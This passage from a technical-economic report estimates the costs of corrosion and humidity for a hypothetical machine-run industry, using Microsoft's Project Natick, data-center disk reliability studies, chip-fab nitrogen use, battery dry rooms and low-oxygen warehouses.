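These percentages are for an economy that includes banks, schools and hospitals, where little metal corrodes. A machine industry would have few of these, so corrosion would cost it a larger share of its output. In the American figures, mining, manufacturing, construction, transportation and utilities together lose 8.8 percent of their output to corrosion, nearly three times the national average. Under the same generous assumptions as before, removing oxygen and water vapor would save an economy made up of these sectors 5.4 percent of its output in direct costs.

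However, some of these costs would disappear along with the people. Robots need no sewers and little drinking water, although power plants and computers may still need water for cooling. Corrosion of motor vehicles costs $23.4 billion, of which $14.5 billion is depreciation, presumably in part because buyers dislike the look of rust. Painting would also become cheaper relative to other work, because most of its cost is in preparing surfaces and applying the paint, which robots could do without scaffolding designed for human safety.

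Since wages distort the dollar figures, a physical measure is also useful. Iannuzzi and Frankel (2022), in *The carbon footprint of steel corrosion*, estimated how much steel the world makes to replace steel that has corroded. They call their three scenarios, 15, 25 and 33 percent of annual production, arbitrary. The upper two come from a decades-old qualitative estimate. The lowest is close to Battelle's finding that corrosion caused 17 percent of American demand for metal ores in the 1970s.

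Steelmaking produced about 10.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2021. Multiplying that by the share of steel made to replace corroded steel gives 1.6 to 3.4 percent of world emissions. Iannuzzi and Frankel also calculate that emissions from replacing corroded steel would reach 4.1 to 9.1 percent of the total by 2030, but mainly because they assume that other emissions fall sharply while those from steel do not.

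Emissions might not matter to a machine industry, but they indicate how much fuel it would burn. Battelle's researchers found that replacing corroded goods took 3.4 percent of American energy production, which is the same order of magnitude as the cost in money. Replacement steel is a small part of the monetary cost. Iannuzzi and Frankel's scenarios imply 290 to 650 million tonnes of it a year by the mid-2020s, which would cost $200 to $450 billion at an assumed price of $700 a tonne. The total cost of corrosion is over $3 trillion.

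### Machines that go out of date before they rust

Corrosion costs an owner little if the machine would have gone to the scrapyard anyway. Let *V* be the price of a machine, $T_c$ the number of years until corrosion ruins it and $T_o$ the number of years until it is obsolete. If $T_c$ is shorter than $T_o$, ending corrosion saves the owner roughly

$$s = V\left(\frac{1}{T_c}-\frac{1}{T_o}\right)$$

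per year, ignoring interest. Otherwise it saves nothing. Take a $50,000 robot that will be obsolete in 5 years and would rust out in 20. Its owner gains nothing from a rust-free atmosphere. A $50,000 transmission tower that rusts out in 50 years but could have served for 100 is different: ending corrosion would save $500 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

The American researchers gave no corrosion cost for electronics or telecommunications, partly because owners replace so much of the equipment before it fails. The defense and airline industries keep their electronics longer, so corrosion is more likely to become a problem there. Random early failures also cost owners money, even when most of their equipment goes out of date before it corrodes. If corrosion destroys one robot in a hundred each year, with half its useful life left on average, the owner loses $250 a year for each robot in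 the fleet. Wear and mechanical damage usually affect mining equipment before rust does, and the only corrosion cost the researchers found for it was $0.1 billion a year for painting in coal mines.

Most of the loss would therefore come from long-lived structures. A machine industry would still need buildings, tanks, bridges, cooling systems and power lines. Even for these, the cost of corrosion can be modest. Corrosion of transmission and distribution equipment, the part of the electricity system most exposed to the weather, cost American utilities $0.6 billion a year, less than 0.3 percent of what customers paid for electricity. Corrosion in nuclear plants, much of which happens in hot water inside the plant, cost utilities seven times as much.

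Rapid growth would further shrink the loss from old structures. If construction grows by 3 percent a year, about 41 percent of everything ever built is more than 30 years old. At 30 percent a year, the share is about 1 in 2,600, so hardly anything has had time to rust through. High returns on investment have a similar effect. An owner who can earn 10 percent a year needs to set aside only about $430 today to replace a $50,000 tower in 50 years, so may reasonably decide not to paint it.

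That growth could not continue for long on one planet. Once it slowed, the structures would age, and machine industry would have to pay to replace them at about the time when it was largest and had the most metal in the open air.

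## Do computers last longer in dry or oxygen-free air?

In an experiment called Project Natick, Microsoft ran hundreds of computers in nitrogen and compared them with similar computers in ordinary air. Few other kinds of machine have been tested this way at that scale.

In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel cylinder, 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, about 36 meters down. According to the company's project page, it held twelve racks of Microsoft's standard servers, which drew 240 kilowatts and ran in dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. Seawater cooled the servers. Nobody could reach them for repairs until a barge crew raised the cylinder in July 2020.

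The trade publication DCD gives the results. Over 25 months and 8 days, 6 of the 855 servers in the cylinder broke, compared with 8 of 135 in an ordinary data center on land. (Microsoft counts 864 servers in the cylinder, which hardly changes the rate.) The land servers therefore failed about eight times as often:

$$\frac{8/135}{6/855} = \frac{5.9\%}{0.70\%} \approx 8.4$$

With so few failures, luck could have shifted this ratio a long way. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

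$$8.4 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/6-1/855+1/8-1/135}}$$

or about 3 to 24. The interval also assumes that servers fail independently, which may be wrong, because each group sat in one place and a single event could have damaged several servers at once.

Some early articles, including TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*, report eight failures underwater. That would lower the ratio to 6.3, with an interval of 2.4 to 17. A count of six fits better with Microsoft's statement that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth the rate on land.

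Microsoft had already sunk a smaller container off California in 2015. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Undersea Data Center*, its single rack ran in pressurized nitrogen for 105 days without a hardware failure. This adds little evidence, because if the rack held 72 servers, as each rack in the later cylinder did, the land failure rate would also have produced fewer than one failure on average in that time.

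### Nitrogen was not the only change

When Microsoft announced the results in 2020, it listed four causes of failure on land: oxygen, humidity, temperature swings, and people bumping into components while replacing others. The cylinder removed or reduced all four at once. The project team hypothesized that the nitrogen and the absence of people mattered most. It sent failed servers, cables and gas samples to headquarters for analysis, partly to learn whether fumes from the cables had changed the gas. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an answer.

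Natick's dry nitrogen contained no oxygen and little water vapor, so the experiment can't show that removing oxygen achieves anything that drying the air would not. Separating the two effects would require running identical servers in two sealed, unoccupied rooms, one filled with dry air and the other with dry nitrogen.

### Why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft confirmed in June 2024 that it had closed the project, according to Canakci (2026) in *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China*. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centers, told DCD, "My team worked on it, and it worked." But she was not building undersea data centers anywhere, and she said the company's research was more focused than before. She gave no figures. In ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, says servers under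 the sea are difficult to repair and upgrade.

The savings from fewer failures are limited. At the rates Natick measured, about 14 percent of servers on land would fail within five years, compared with less than 2 percent in the cylinder. If a server that fails early has half its working life left on average, the cylinder saves about 6 percent of what the servers cost. This estimate leaves out the cost of interruptions, but it assumes that nobody on land can repair a broken server. An undersea operator must also pay for a pressure vessel, cables and a barge. Ben Cutler, who led the project, said in 2020 that the failure rate was considerably lower than his economic model required for an undersea data center to match the cost of one on land. Microsoft built no more of them, so evidently the lower failure rate was not a sufficient reason to continue.

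Microsoft could have run the servers in nitrogen on land. The cylinder could hold at most 75 cubic meters of gas, or about 90 kilograms of nitrogen, which costs very little compared with 864 servers. The team hoped to apply what it learned to data centers on land. But when DCD asked Walsh about data centers run by robots without people, she was mainly interested in machines that could move heavy servers, and said the company still needed staff.

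### A million disks in dry and humid buildings

Much better evidence on moisture comes from Microsoft's ordinary data centers. In *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters*, Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues (2016) tracked 1.07 million disks in nine of these centers for one and a half to four years. They focused on disks because disks accounted for 89 percent of hardware failures on average.

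In the study, a building counts as hot if the temperature inside is above 24 °C for at least a tenth of the year, and humid if the relative humidity inside is above 60 percent for at least that long. Some of the buildings use chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Others rely on cooling towers, which evaporate water, and run chillers only in hot weather. The rest blow filtered outside air past the servers.

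| Conditions inside | Cooling | Disks | Disks failing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, dry | Chillers | 117,000 | 1.5% |
| Cool, dry | Outside air | 24,000 | 1.8% |
| Hot, dry | Chillers | 16,000 | 2.0% |
| Cool, dry | Cooling towers | 146,000 | 2.1% |
| Hot, dry | Cooling towers | 100,000 | 2.3% |
| Hot, humid | Outside air | 168,000 | 3.1% |
| Hot, humid | Outside air | 213,000 | 5.1% |
| Hot, humid | Outside air | 124,000 | 5.1% |
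| Hot, humid | Outside air | 161,000 | 5.4% |

The failure rate, weighted by the number of disks, was 2.0 percent a year in the dry buildings and 4.7 percent in the humid ones. All four humid buildings use outside air, which can also carry corrosive gases, so moisture may not be the only cause. But outside air did little harm in the cool, dry building that used it.

The timing of failures in the first humid building (the one with a 3.1 percent rate) also points to moisture. During the humid summer of 2013, disks there failed four to five times as often as before for about three months, and technicians found corrosion on them. The previous summer had caused no such jump. Manousakis and colleagues infer that damage accumulates, so that the first summer weakened the disks and the second caused many of them to fail.

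The parts that failed fit this explanation. A disk's platters sit inside a case, while its circuit board and connector are exposed to the air. For the most common disk model in the humid building, 66 percent of failures involved the board or the connection, compared with 33 percent in the hot, dry building with chillers. Applying these shares to the overall failure rates gives a fault rate for exposed parts of about 2.0 percent a year in the humid building and 0.7 percent in the dry one. Other faults were slightly rarer in the humid building, at 1.1 percent against 1.3 percent, so its extra failures were all in exposed parts.

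Manousakis and colleagues turned this into a formula for the failure rate:

$$f = A_T\left(f_m + f_c\,e^{b(H-H_0)}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the rate of mechanical faults and $f_c$ is the rate of faults in exposed parts, both at a reference temperature and humidity $H_0$. $H$ is the actual relative humidity in percent, and $A_T$ is a factor that rises with temperature. Fitting the formula to data from part of the humid building gave $b = 0.065$, so each extra 10 percentage points of relative humidity nearly doubles the fault rate in exposed parts.

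Because the damage rises exponentially with humidity, average humidity can understate it. The humid building averaged 43 percent humidity, lower than the steady 50 percent in the hot, dry one. But by the formula, air that spends half its time at 70 percent and half at 16 percent causes three times as many faults in exposed parts as air that stays at 43 percent.

The formula predicted a failure rate of 3.04 percent for the rest of the humid building, and the actual rate was 3.18 percent. This was a fairly easy test, since those disks had gone through the same summers in the same place. Temperature contributed only 8 percent of the predicted rate.

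In the hot, dry building, faults in exposed parts made up a third of disk failures, so dry nitrogen would have cut failures by a third if it had prevented every one of those faults. Natick's failures fell by 88 percent, and even the cautious end of its confidence interval implies a fall of about two-thirds. The comparison is imperfect because Natick's figures are for servers rather than disks, and its land servers may have stood in worse air than the disks in the hot, dry building. Ordinary disks also have a small breathing hole, so nitrogen would have reached their insides. Still, the comparison suggests that steady temperatures, the absence of people or luck accounted for a good part of Natick's lower failure rate.

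Owners can also lower the relative humidity around a disk without extra equipment by placing it behind the server's hot processors. Servers in the cool, dry building that used outside air had this layout. The air warmed from about 20 to 42 °C before it reached the disks, which lowered its relative humidity from 44 to 13 percent. Manousakis and colleagues estimate that the same layout would have cut the failure rate in the humid building from 3.1 to 2.7 percent. The gain is modest because hotter disks have more mechanical faults.

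### Cheap cooling was worth more than dry air

Chillers could have kept all of Microsoft's data centers dry, but Manousakis and colleagues calculate that they cost far more than the disks they save. They compared a building that had chillers with the worst of the humid buildings, which lost 5.4 percent of its disks a year. They priced a replacement disk at $100 and electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

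For a data center with one megawatt of computers, their figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Chillers | Outside air |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | $2.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Electricity for cooling, per year | $405,000 | $49,000 |
| Extra disk failures, per year | none | $54,000 |

The last figure follows from their finding that outside air cuts the total by about 74 percent over 20 years. The owner spends $54,000 more a year on disks but saves $356,000 a year on electricity and $1.8 million at the start. Chillers would break even only if each failed disk cost over $800. The calculation leaves out labor and assumes software keeps spare copies of the data, as large operators' software already does.

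An owner with a million disks and good records of how they failed could choose between dry and humid air, and humid air was cheaper even though it more than doubled the failure rate. Of the evidence on computers, this comes closest to a market price for dry air.

Protecting hardware from humid air makes more sense now than it did in 2016, because AI servers cost much more per megawatt. Suppose a megawatt of AI servers costs $30 million, and the servers fail as often as Natick's did on land. If air and moisture cause a third of the failures, as in the hot, dry building, preventing those failures would save about 2.4 percent of the purchase price over five years. That is about $140,000 a year, nearly three times the yearly cost of the extra disks. This estimate assumes protection from both oxygen and water vapor, but drying the air would probably achieve most of the savings.

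### Static electricity in very dry air

Very dry air also raises the risk of damage from static electricity. People build up an electric charge as they walk across a floor, and if they then touch a server, the spark can disrupt or destroy a chip. In humid air, a thin film of moisture on floors and shoes lets the charge leak away, but the charge accumulates in dry air and would do the same in dry nitrogen.

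For decades, data center operators added water vapor to the air. *Humidity Control in Data Centers* (Sorell and Herrlin, 2017) explains that they first did so because paper jammed in fast printers and punch-card readers when the humidity changed by as little as 5 points. After the printers moved to other rooms, preventing static became the main reason. Many humidifiers boiled water, which used energy and heated the room. In some halls, one cooling unit removed moisture while another added it.

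The recommended range comes from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. It has become much drier at the lower end:

| Edition | Driest air recommended | Most humid air recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 40% relative humidity | 55% relative humidity |
| 2008 and 2011 | Dew point of 5.5 °C | 60%, and a dew point of 15 °C |
| 2015 | Dew point of −9 °C | 60%, and a dew point of 15 °C |
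| 2021 | Dew point of −9 °C | 70% in clean air or 50% in corrosive air, and a dew point of 15 °C |

At room temperature, a dew point of −9 °C means a relative humidity of about 8 percent, which is drier than most deserts. The 2015 change followed experiments that ASHRAE paid for. *Determination of the Effect of Humidity on the Probability of ESD Failure* (Moradian, 2014) describes how people walked in a fixed pattern on different floors and in different shoes while researchers measured the voltage they built up. Dangerous voltages were too rare to observe directly, so the researchers estimated their likelihood by extending the measured distribution and comparing it with the voltages that equipment can withstand. The results are estimates of relative risk in hypothetical data centers, and the researchers did not count actual server failures.

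Data Center Knowledge's *ASHRAE's Pursuit of Lower Humidity in Data Centers* reports that lowering the humidity from 25 to 8 percent made little difference to static when floors were designed to drain it. Sorell and Herrlin add that the telephone industry's standard set no lower limit on humidity for many years. A hall without people would lack the main source of static, although the owner would still need to ground any robots that rolled around in it. Static is therefore a weak argument against keeping computers in dry air.

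Upsite Technologies' *Major Changes to ASHRAE's 5th Edition of Thermal Guidelines* (2024) explains that the 2021 edition revised the upper humidity limit because of research on pollution. Operators can now test the air by leaving strips of copper and silver in it. If the strips corrode slowly, the guidelines allow humidity of up to 70 percent. ASHRAE's guidance thus treats moisture as a problem mainly in combination with corrosive gases, and it doesn't recommend removing oxygen.

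### Undersea data centers after Natick

Chinese companies took up the idea that Microsoft dropped. HiCloud, a subsidiary of the marine technology firm Highlander, placed servers off the island of Hainan and then built a larger site at Lingang, about 10 kilometers off Shanghai. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) reports that the Lingang site began operating in May 2026 and has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts. The article promotes the project for using 22.8 percent less electricity, no fresh water and over 90 percent less land, but it doesn't mention longer-lasting servers.

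HiCloud's general manager claims in w.media's *Beneath the waves* (2025) that the Hainan site has had no server failures and needed no maintenance. That would be even better than Natick's record. MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers* says that each Hainan cabin can hold up to 500 servers, and at Natick's underwater failure rate a full cabin would lose one or two a year. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many servers ran and for how long.

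It isn't clear what gas the Chinese cabins contain. DCD's *China's Highlander completes first commercial underwater data center, looks for exports* notes that sealed cabins can exclude oxygen and dust, and that nitrogen made Microsoft's servers more reliable, but doesn't specify what Highlander uses. The Star's *China trials 'energy-saving' underwater data centres* (2025) reports that maintenance crews at Lingang can reach the main pod by an elevator from a section above the water. This suggests that the crews can breathe the gas, at least during visits. Salt water also adds a corrosion problem that a building on land would not have, and HiCloud protects the steel capsule with a coating that contains glass flakes.

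Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reports that the power equipment at Lingang stands on a platform above the surface, which cuts maintenance costs. This is another departure from Natick's sealed box, and HiCloud evidently accepts some exposure to sea air in exchange for access to its equipment. The company wants to build a 500-megawatt site next, but an analyst in Fierce Network's *China's HiCloud goes under the sea with new data center* calls such projects a proof of concept, or even a marketing gimmick.

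### Liquid cooling and nitrogen on land

Engineers have separated computers from outside air more to cool AI processors than to prevent corrosion. One rack of Nvidia's recent processors can draw over 120 kilowatts, so two racks can use as much power as all twelve of Natick's. Moving air can barely carry that much heat out of so small a space. The most common solution, according to ITPro, is to pump liquid through a metal plate on each chip. Another is to submerge the whole server in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity.

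Submerged circuit boards have little contact with air, though some oxygen and moisture dissolve in the liquid. Metal plates cover only part of a board and leave the rest exposed to the hall's air. But a hall cooled this way needs much less airflow and no outside air for cooling, so its owner can keep the same air inside and dry it cheaply. Sorell and Herrlin point out that if no surface in the cooling system is colder than the dew point, outside air entering the hall is almost the only thing that changes its moisture. Most of that air is brought in for people, so a hall without them could operate with very little.

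Liquid cooling also causes corrosion inside the pipes and plates, which operators control with additives in the coolant. Removing oxygen from the atmosphere would do little to reduce this corrosion because the cooling loops are already closed.

Nitrogen-filled halls on land seem to be rare or nonexistent, although a company could run one without announcing it. Many data centers keep nitrogen or argon on hand to put out fires. A few constantly hold the oxygen at around 15 percent so that fires can't easily start, but that is still far too much oxygen to protect wet metal. Data centers also use many disks filled with helium, because the platters spin more easily in a light gas. Operators will buy unusual gases when they see a benefit, but apparently not to prevent corrosion in whole halls.

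Companies are more willing to pay for dry surroundings than for oxygen-free ones. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* cites an investigation by SourceMaterial and the Guardian, which found that many companies had built data centers in places such as Arizona and parts of Spain because dry air is less likely to damage equipment. Cheap land and sunshine were presumably also reasons for choosing these places.

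Nitrogen may be worth more to a machine industry than today's choices suggest. People lose consciousness within seconds in pure nitrogen, so a hall full of it needs airlocks, oxygen alarms and breathing equipment for anyone who enters. A site without people would avoid most of that expense. The owner would fill the hall once and then replace whatever leaked out. A hall of 10,000 cubic meters holds less than 12 tonnes of nitrogen, which the owner could take from the outside air.

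## How do factories already keep oxygen and water away from what they make, and at what price?

Chip factories buy far more nitrogen than a sealed data center would need, yet their staff work in ordinary air. Festo's *Reduce nitrogen consumption* puts a large plant's use at up to 50,000 cubic meters an hour. Nearly all of the nitrogen flows through pipes, machines and small boxes.

### A wafer's route through a chip factory

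A chip factory takes months to build hundreds of chips on a wafer, a silicon disk usually 300 millimeters across. The cleanroom around the wafer contains outside air that has passed through very fine dust filters. Typical conditions are 22 °C and 42 percent relative humidity, held to within half a degree and 2 percentage points. The air keeps all its oxygen and is more humid than the air in many heated offices in winter. Much drier air would make static harder to control. According to *A comparative study on energy performance assessment for HVAC systems*, air conditioning for such cleanrooms takes about ten times as much energy as cooling for comfort, presumably in large part because the fans must push so much air through filters.

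Between steps, 25 wafers at a time wait in a closed plastic carrier of about 50 liters. Bare silicon slowly grows an oxide skin while it waits, and exposed copper oxidizes too. At room temperature the silicon needs both oxygen and moisture for this, much as steel does to rust. *Effect of FOUP Atmosphere Control on Process Wafer Integrity* recommends flushing the carrier with nitrogen to prevent oxide growth and corrosion. (FOUP, for front-opening unified pod, is the industry's name for the carrier.)

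Moisture also does damage together with acids that collect between the wafers in their carrier. *Yield enhancement through new solutions for queue time containment* (2008) reports that the two made crystals grow on etched wafers. Pumping the gas out of the carrier stopped the crystals and raised the yield, the share of chips that work, by up to 7 percent. Cleaner air outside the carrier would not have helped much if the acids came from the wafers themselves.

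Wafer carriers are hard to keep dry. Water vapor seeping into a closed polycarbonate carrier raises the humidity inside from zero to over 20 percent in two hours. If the door is open and no dry air is flowing in, the inside reaches the humidity of the room within four minutes. Engineers can keep the humidity below 10 percent by blowing dry air into the carrier and across the opening, but too strong a flow shakes the wafers and can break them.

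In *Managing oxide growth on in-process storage wafers for cost and yield impact*, Suresh Biligiri of Rorze Automation, which makes wafer storage equipment, describes a cabinet that flushes each stack of 25 wafers with 5 liters of nitrogen a minute, or 20 while a slot is open. After 21 days, the wafers had grown less than 1.7 ångströms of oxide, which is less than one atomic layer. Biligiri says the cabinet saves $900,000 to $1.7 million a year. Cleaning a wafer costs $1.90 to $3.60, so those savings equal the cost of about 470,000 cleanings a year, or 1,300 a day. A factory that would otherwise do fewer repeat cleanings would save less.

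Many processing steps happen in vacuum chambers. Even at a billionth of atmospheric pressure, the remaining gas molecules hit each spot on a surface about once a second, so a reactive film can pick up a layer of oxygen or water in seconds. The machines that print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light have the strictest conditions. Air absorbs this light within about a millimeter, so the path from the lamp to the wafer must be nearly empty.

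The makers of these machines let in hydrogen at 0.01 to 0.1 millibar, about 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 of atmospheric pressure. The light splits some of the hydrogen into single atoms, which turn carbon and tin on the mirrors into gases that a pump can remove. Traces of water and oxygen still oxidize the mirrors under the light, even at pressures far below that of the hydrogen, according to *Creating a Controlled Gas Environment for Lifetime Testing of EUV Optics* (Huijser, van Putten and van der Lans, 2019). Operators usually remove moisture from the walls of a vacuum chamber by heating it, but they cannot do that with these machines after installation. Removing oxygen and water vapor from Earth's air would make leaks less harmful, but the machines would still need their vacuum because nitrogen also absorbs the light.

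The same factory also buys oxygen. In a furnace at roughly 900 to 1,100 °C, oxygen or steam grows the glassy oxide that insulates parts of a chip:

$$\mathrm{Si + O_2 \rightarrow SiO_2} \qquad \mathrm{Si + 2H_2O \rightarrow SiO_2 + 2H_2}$$

Steam grows an oxide film on a wafer several times faster than dry oxygen does, but dry oxygen gives a denser film. Air Liquide's *On-site gas generation* advertises plants for chipmakers that supply 120 to 600 cubic meters of very pure oxygen an hour, alongside nitrogen plants that supply 4,000 cubic meters an hour or more. Chipmakers want oxygen and water vapor present only where and when they choose, because the same gases that are raw materials in the furnace ruin wafers in the carrier.

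The strictly controlled volume is small. In a factory with 10,000 carriers and a cleanroom of 100,000 cubic meters, the carriers would hold about 500 cubic meters of gas in total, or half a percent of the room's volume.

### The price of nitrogen and of dry air

Small plants usually make nitrogen by pressure swing adsorption, in which compressed air flows through a bed of porous carbon. Oxygen enters the pores faster than nitrogen does, so mostly nitrogen comes out the far end. When the bed fills with oxygen, the operator drops the pressure to release it and switches to a second bed. Schytt, Biegler and Jørgensen (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation of Nitrogen Generation by Pressure Swing Adsorption for Power-to-Ammonia*, give the purity as 95 percent or more. The equipment maker Minnuo says the process uses 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic meter, which would cost 2 to 3.5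 cents at the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Microsoft's disk study assumed.

Purer nitrogen costs more. A table in Compressed Air Best Practices' *Managing the Energy Cost of Onsite Nitrogen Generators* works out to about 1.5 cents per cubic meter at 95 percent purity, 14 cents at 99.9 percent and 67 cents at 99.999 percent, if the generator runs all year. The 67-cent figure implies compressing 87 cubic meters of air for each cubic meter of nitrogen, many times what such generators normally need, so it is doubtful that the cost rises this steeply.

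Large plants instead cool air until it liquefies and then distill it. *Decarbonisation options for the Dutch industrial gases production* (Cioli, Schure and van Dam, 2021) reports that making a tonne of oxygen this way takes 0.6 to 1.8 gigajoules of electricity and yields 4 tonnes of nitrogen as a by-product. Even if all the electricity is counted toward the nitrogen, that is only 0.05 to 0.16 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter. At that rate, the electricity for 50,000 cubic meters an hour costs at most about $5 million a year. The chip factory that uses this nitrogen can cost over $10 billion to build, so getting it free from the atmosphere would save the owner very little.

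Drying air takes less than a tenth of the energy per cubic meter that a small nitrogen plant uses. Air at 20 °C and 80 percent humidity holds about 14 grams of water per cubic meter. Driers that absorb the water and then bake it out need roughly 5,000 to 7,000 kilojoules per kilogram of water, so drying a cubic meter almost completely takes 0.02 to 0.03 kilowatt-hours, mostly as heat.

SEMI S23 is the chip industry's guide to saving energy in chipmaking machines. In *Discussion on Energy-Saving Design of Semiconductor Equipment Based on SEMI S23*, Ma uses 150 field reports to estimate that nitrogen accounts for 0.1 to 8 percent of the energy these machines use, and compressed dry air for 0.1 to 3 percent. The guide recommends replacing nitrogen with compressed dry air, according to Jones (2022) in *SEMI's S23 Standard*. This suggests that dry air could replace much of the nitrogen used in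 chip factories.

### Battery dry rooms

Battery makers spend heavily on removing water from factory air but mostly leave the oxygen in it. The lithium salt in most battery cells reacts with water and releases hydrofluoric acid, which damages the cell. Some newer solid electrolytes react with moisture to form hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, as Volta Foundation's *The ‘Not-So-Dry’ Topic of Battery Dry Rooms* explains.

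Workers assemble lithium-ion battery cells in rooms with a dew point of −35 to −45 °C, according to AFRY's *Lithium ion battery production*. Air that dry contains about 0.1 grams of water per kilogram or less. The engineering firm also sees a trend toward dew points of −60 °C, and below −80 °C where machines fill the cells with electrolyte.

The air blown into a dry room has to be drier than the room itself, because it must carry off the moisture that people and leaks add. Degen, Winter and colleagues (2023) note in *Energy consumption of current and future production of lithium-ion and post lithium-ion* that a factory supplies air with a dew point of −60 °C to hold a room at a dew point of −40 °C. Each kilogram of that air can remove only 0.07 grams of water. If a worker gives off 100 grams of water an hour through breath and sweat, the factory needs over 1,100 cubic meters of this air an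 hour for that worker.

An engineer at Exyte, which builds factories, makes the same point in the company's *Driving sustainable battery production forward*, calling the people inside a dry room the biggest risk to it. Unlike robots, people give off moisture. According to the trade magazine E-Mobility Engineering, two extra workers in an enclosure designed for four can raise the dew point to a dangerous level.

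Degen and colleagues identify dry rooms as the largest user of energy in making lithium-ion cells. A factory uses 20 to 29 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of capacity in nickel-based cells, and 37.5 for the cheaper lithium iron phosphate type, not counting the energy used to produce the materials. Estimates of the share used by clean and dry rooms reach 43 percent. UKBIC's *Pathways to reduce energy consumption in lithium ion battery cell manufacturing* also places dry rooms among the top three users, along with drying the electrodes and charging the cells for the first time.

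electrive's *Fraunhofer FFB spin-off aims to commercialise mobile clean and dry rooms* (2026) reports that the research institute Fraunhofer FFB attributes around a third of the production cost of cells to air conditioning alone. This cannot be a third of the full cost including materials. Even if all 37.5 kilowatt-hours used to make each kilowatt-hour of cells went to air conditioning, they would cost $3.75 at 10 cents each, while the cells sell for tens of dollars per kilowatt-hour.

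### Argon, sealed devices and dried cables

Welders protect far smaller volumes. In arc welding, a gas such as argon flows from a nozzle over the molten metal and keeps air away for the few seconds the metal takes to solidify. Cioli and colleagues report that the world produced about 700,000 tonnes of argon in 2016, and their market figures imply a price of very roughly 50 cents a kilogram, or $1 per cubic meter. Printers that build metal parts by melting powder with a laser enclose the process in a chamber, usually with less than about 0.1 percent oxygen. The parts are moved into ordinary air after they cool.

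Other machines stay sealed throughout their use. The motor of a household refrigerator runs inside a welded steel shell, surrounded by refrigerant and oil, and commonly lasts more than ten years without maintenance. A light bulb's tungsten filament glows in argon and nitrogen. Many large transformers have a layer of nitrogen over their oil to keep it from absorbing oxygen and moisture. Helium-filled disk drives have welded lids because helium escapes through ordinary gaskets, and the seal also keeps moisture away from the platters.

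Such a seal costs almost nothing to run, since nobody has to replace any gas. But a technician cannot open a helium drive, change a part and close it again, so owners throw the drive away when a part fails. This kind of seal therefore suits cheap, mass-produced devices better than a large machine with one worn bearing.

Even a huge outdoor structure, such as a suspension bridge, may have only a small volume of air worth controlling. Each main cable is a bundle of thousands of steel wires with gaps between them. Engineers wrap the bundle tightly and blow dry air through the gaps to keep the relative humidity below 40 percent, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Suspension Bridge Cable Dehumidification*. By the time work began on the corroded cables of Scotland's Forth Road Bridge, all of Japan's suspension bridges already had such systems as a precaution, according to ENR's *British Engineers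 Tackle Corroded Cables on Trio*. The Forth bridge was the first to use one against corrosion that had already begun.

A dehumidification system for the cables of the twin Delaware Memorial Bridge cost $35 million, according to Claims Journal's *Delaware Steel Suspension Bridge Gets $35M Dehumidifier* (2017). If each of the four cables is half a meter thick and a little over a kilometer long, and a fifth of its volume is gaps, together they hold about 200 cubic meters of air. Drying that much air can have used hardly any of the money, most of which presumably paid for wrapping the cables and for crews working high above a river. The bridge authority could have used nitrogen for little extra money, but dry air was enough.

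### Warehouses with too little oxygen to burn

The largest buildings with altered air are warehouses that use it to prevent fires. These warehouses and a few data centers add nitrogen to hold oxygen at about 15 percent, too little to sustain a flame, according to Atlas Copco's *Fire suppression and prevention with nitrogen for industrial facilities*. The exact limit depends on the goods stored. The method suits automated warehouses because few people enter them, and KION's *Fire Prevention through Oxygen Reduction* (2021) promotes it for them.

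Low-oxygen storage lets frozen-food stores fit in more goods because the racks don't need sprinkler pipes, according to a presentation to the fire engineers' society SFPE. But it is still a niche, according to a specialist in *Fighting Fire* (2024), a GCCA magazine article for the cold-storage industry that lists equipment space and energy costs among the drawbacks. Insurers have also been cautious. FM, a large industrial insurer, has now approved a system for buildings it covers, but Exponent (2025) warns that owners must keep checking for leaks and for changes in what they store. Recommendations in NZ Manufacturer (2025) include oxygen sensors in every key part of the building, tightness tests and a continuing record of leakage.

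Leakage decides the cost. If outside air leaks in at a rate *q* and the owner feeds in pure nitrogen at a rate *Q*, the oxygen settles at

$$x = 20.9\% \times \frac{q}{q+Q}$$

Holding oxygen at 15 percent takes 0.4 cubic meters of nitrogen for each cubic meter of air that leaks in. Holding it at 0.5 percent takes 41 cubic meters, about a hundred times as much. An owner who wants almost no oxygen therefore has to stop air from leaking in, by sealing the building tightly and keeping the pressure inside slightly higher than outside so that gas only leaks out.

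### A robot factory under nitrogen

Suppose the owner of a factory with no people inside wants to keep it dry, with less than 0.5 percent oxygen. The factory is 100 meters long, 100 wide and 10 high, so its volume is 100,000 cubic meters. If it leaked like a typical new warehouse, it might lose a quarter of its gas every hour at slight overpressure. Replacing that gas with nitrogen, at half a kilowatt-hour per cubic meter, would cost $7.7 million a year in electricity, so the building needs a gas-tight lining.

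If the lining reduced leakage to 5 percent of the volume a day, the building would be over a hundred times tighter than the warehouse. Fruit growers achieve similar tightness in smaller rooms, where apples keep for months at 1 to 3 percent oxygen. Sealing the building completely would be a mistake, because the weather can change the outside air pressure by 1 percent in a day or two, which would put a load of about 1,000 tonnes on the roof if gas could not get in or out.

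Deliveries also use nitrogen. If a dozen loads a day pass through a 100-cubic-meter airlock, and flushing it for each load takes four times its volume in nitrogen, that adds about 5,000 cubic meters a day. The total is then about 10,000 cubic meters a day, or 420 an hour. A large chip factory's nitrogen supply could serve some 120 factories like this one.

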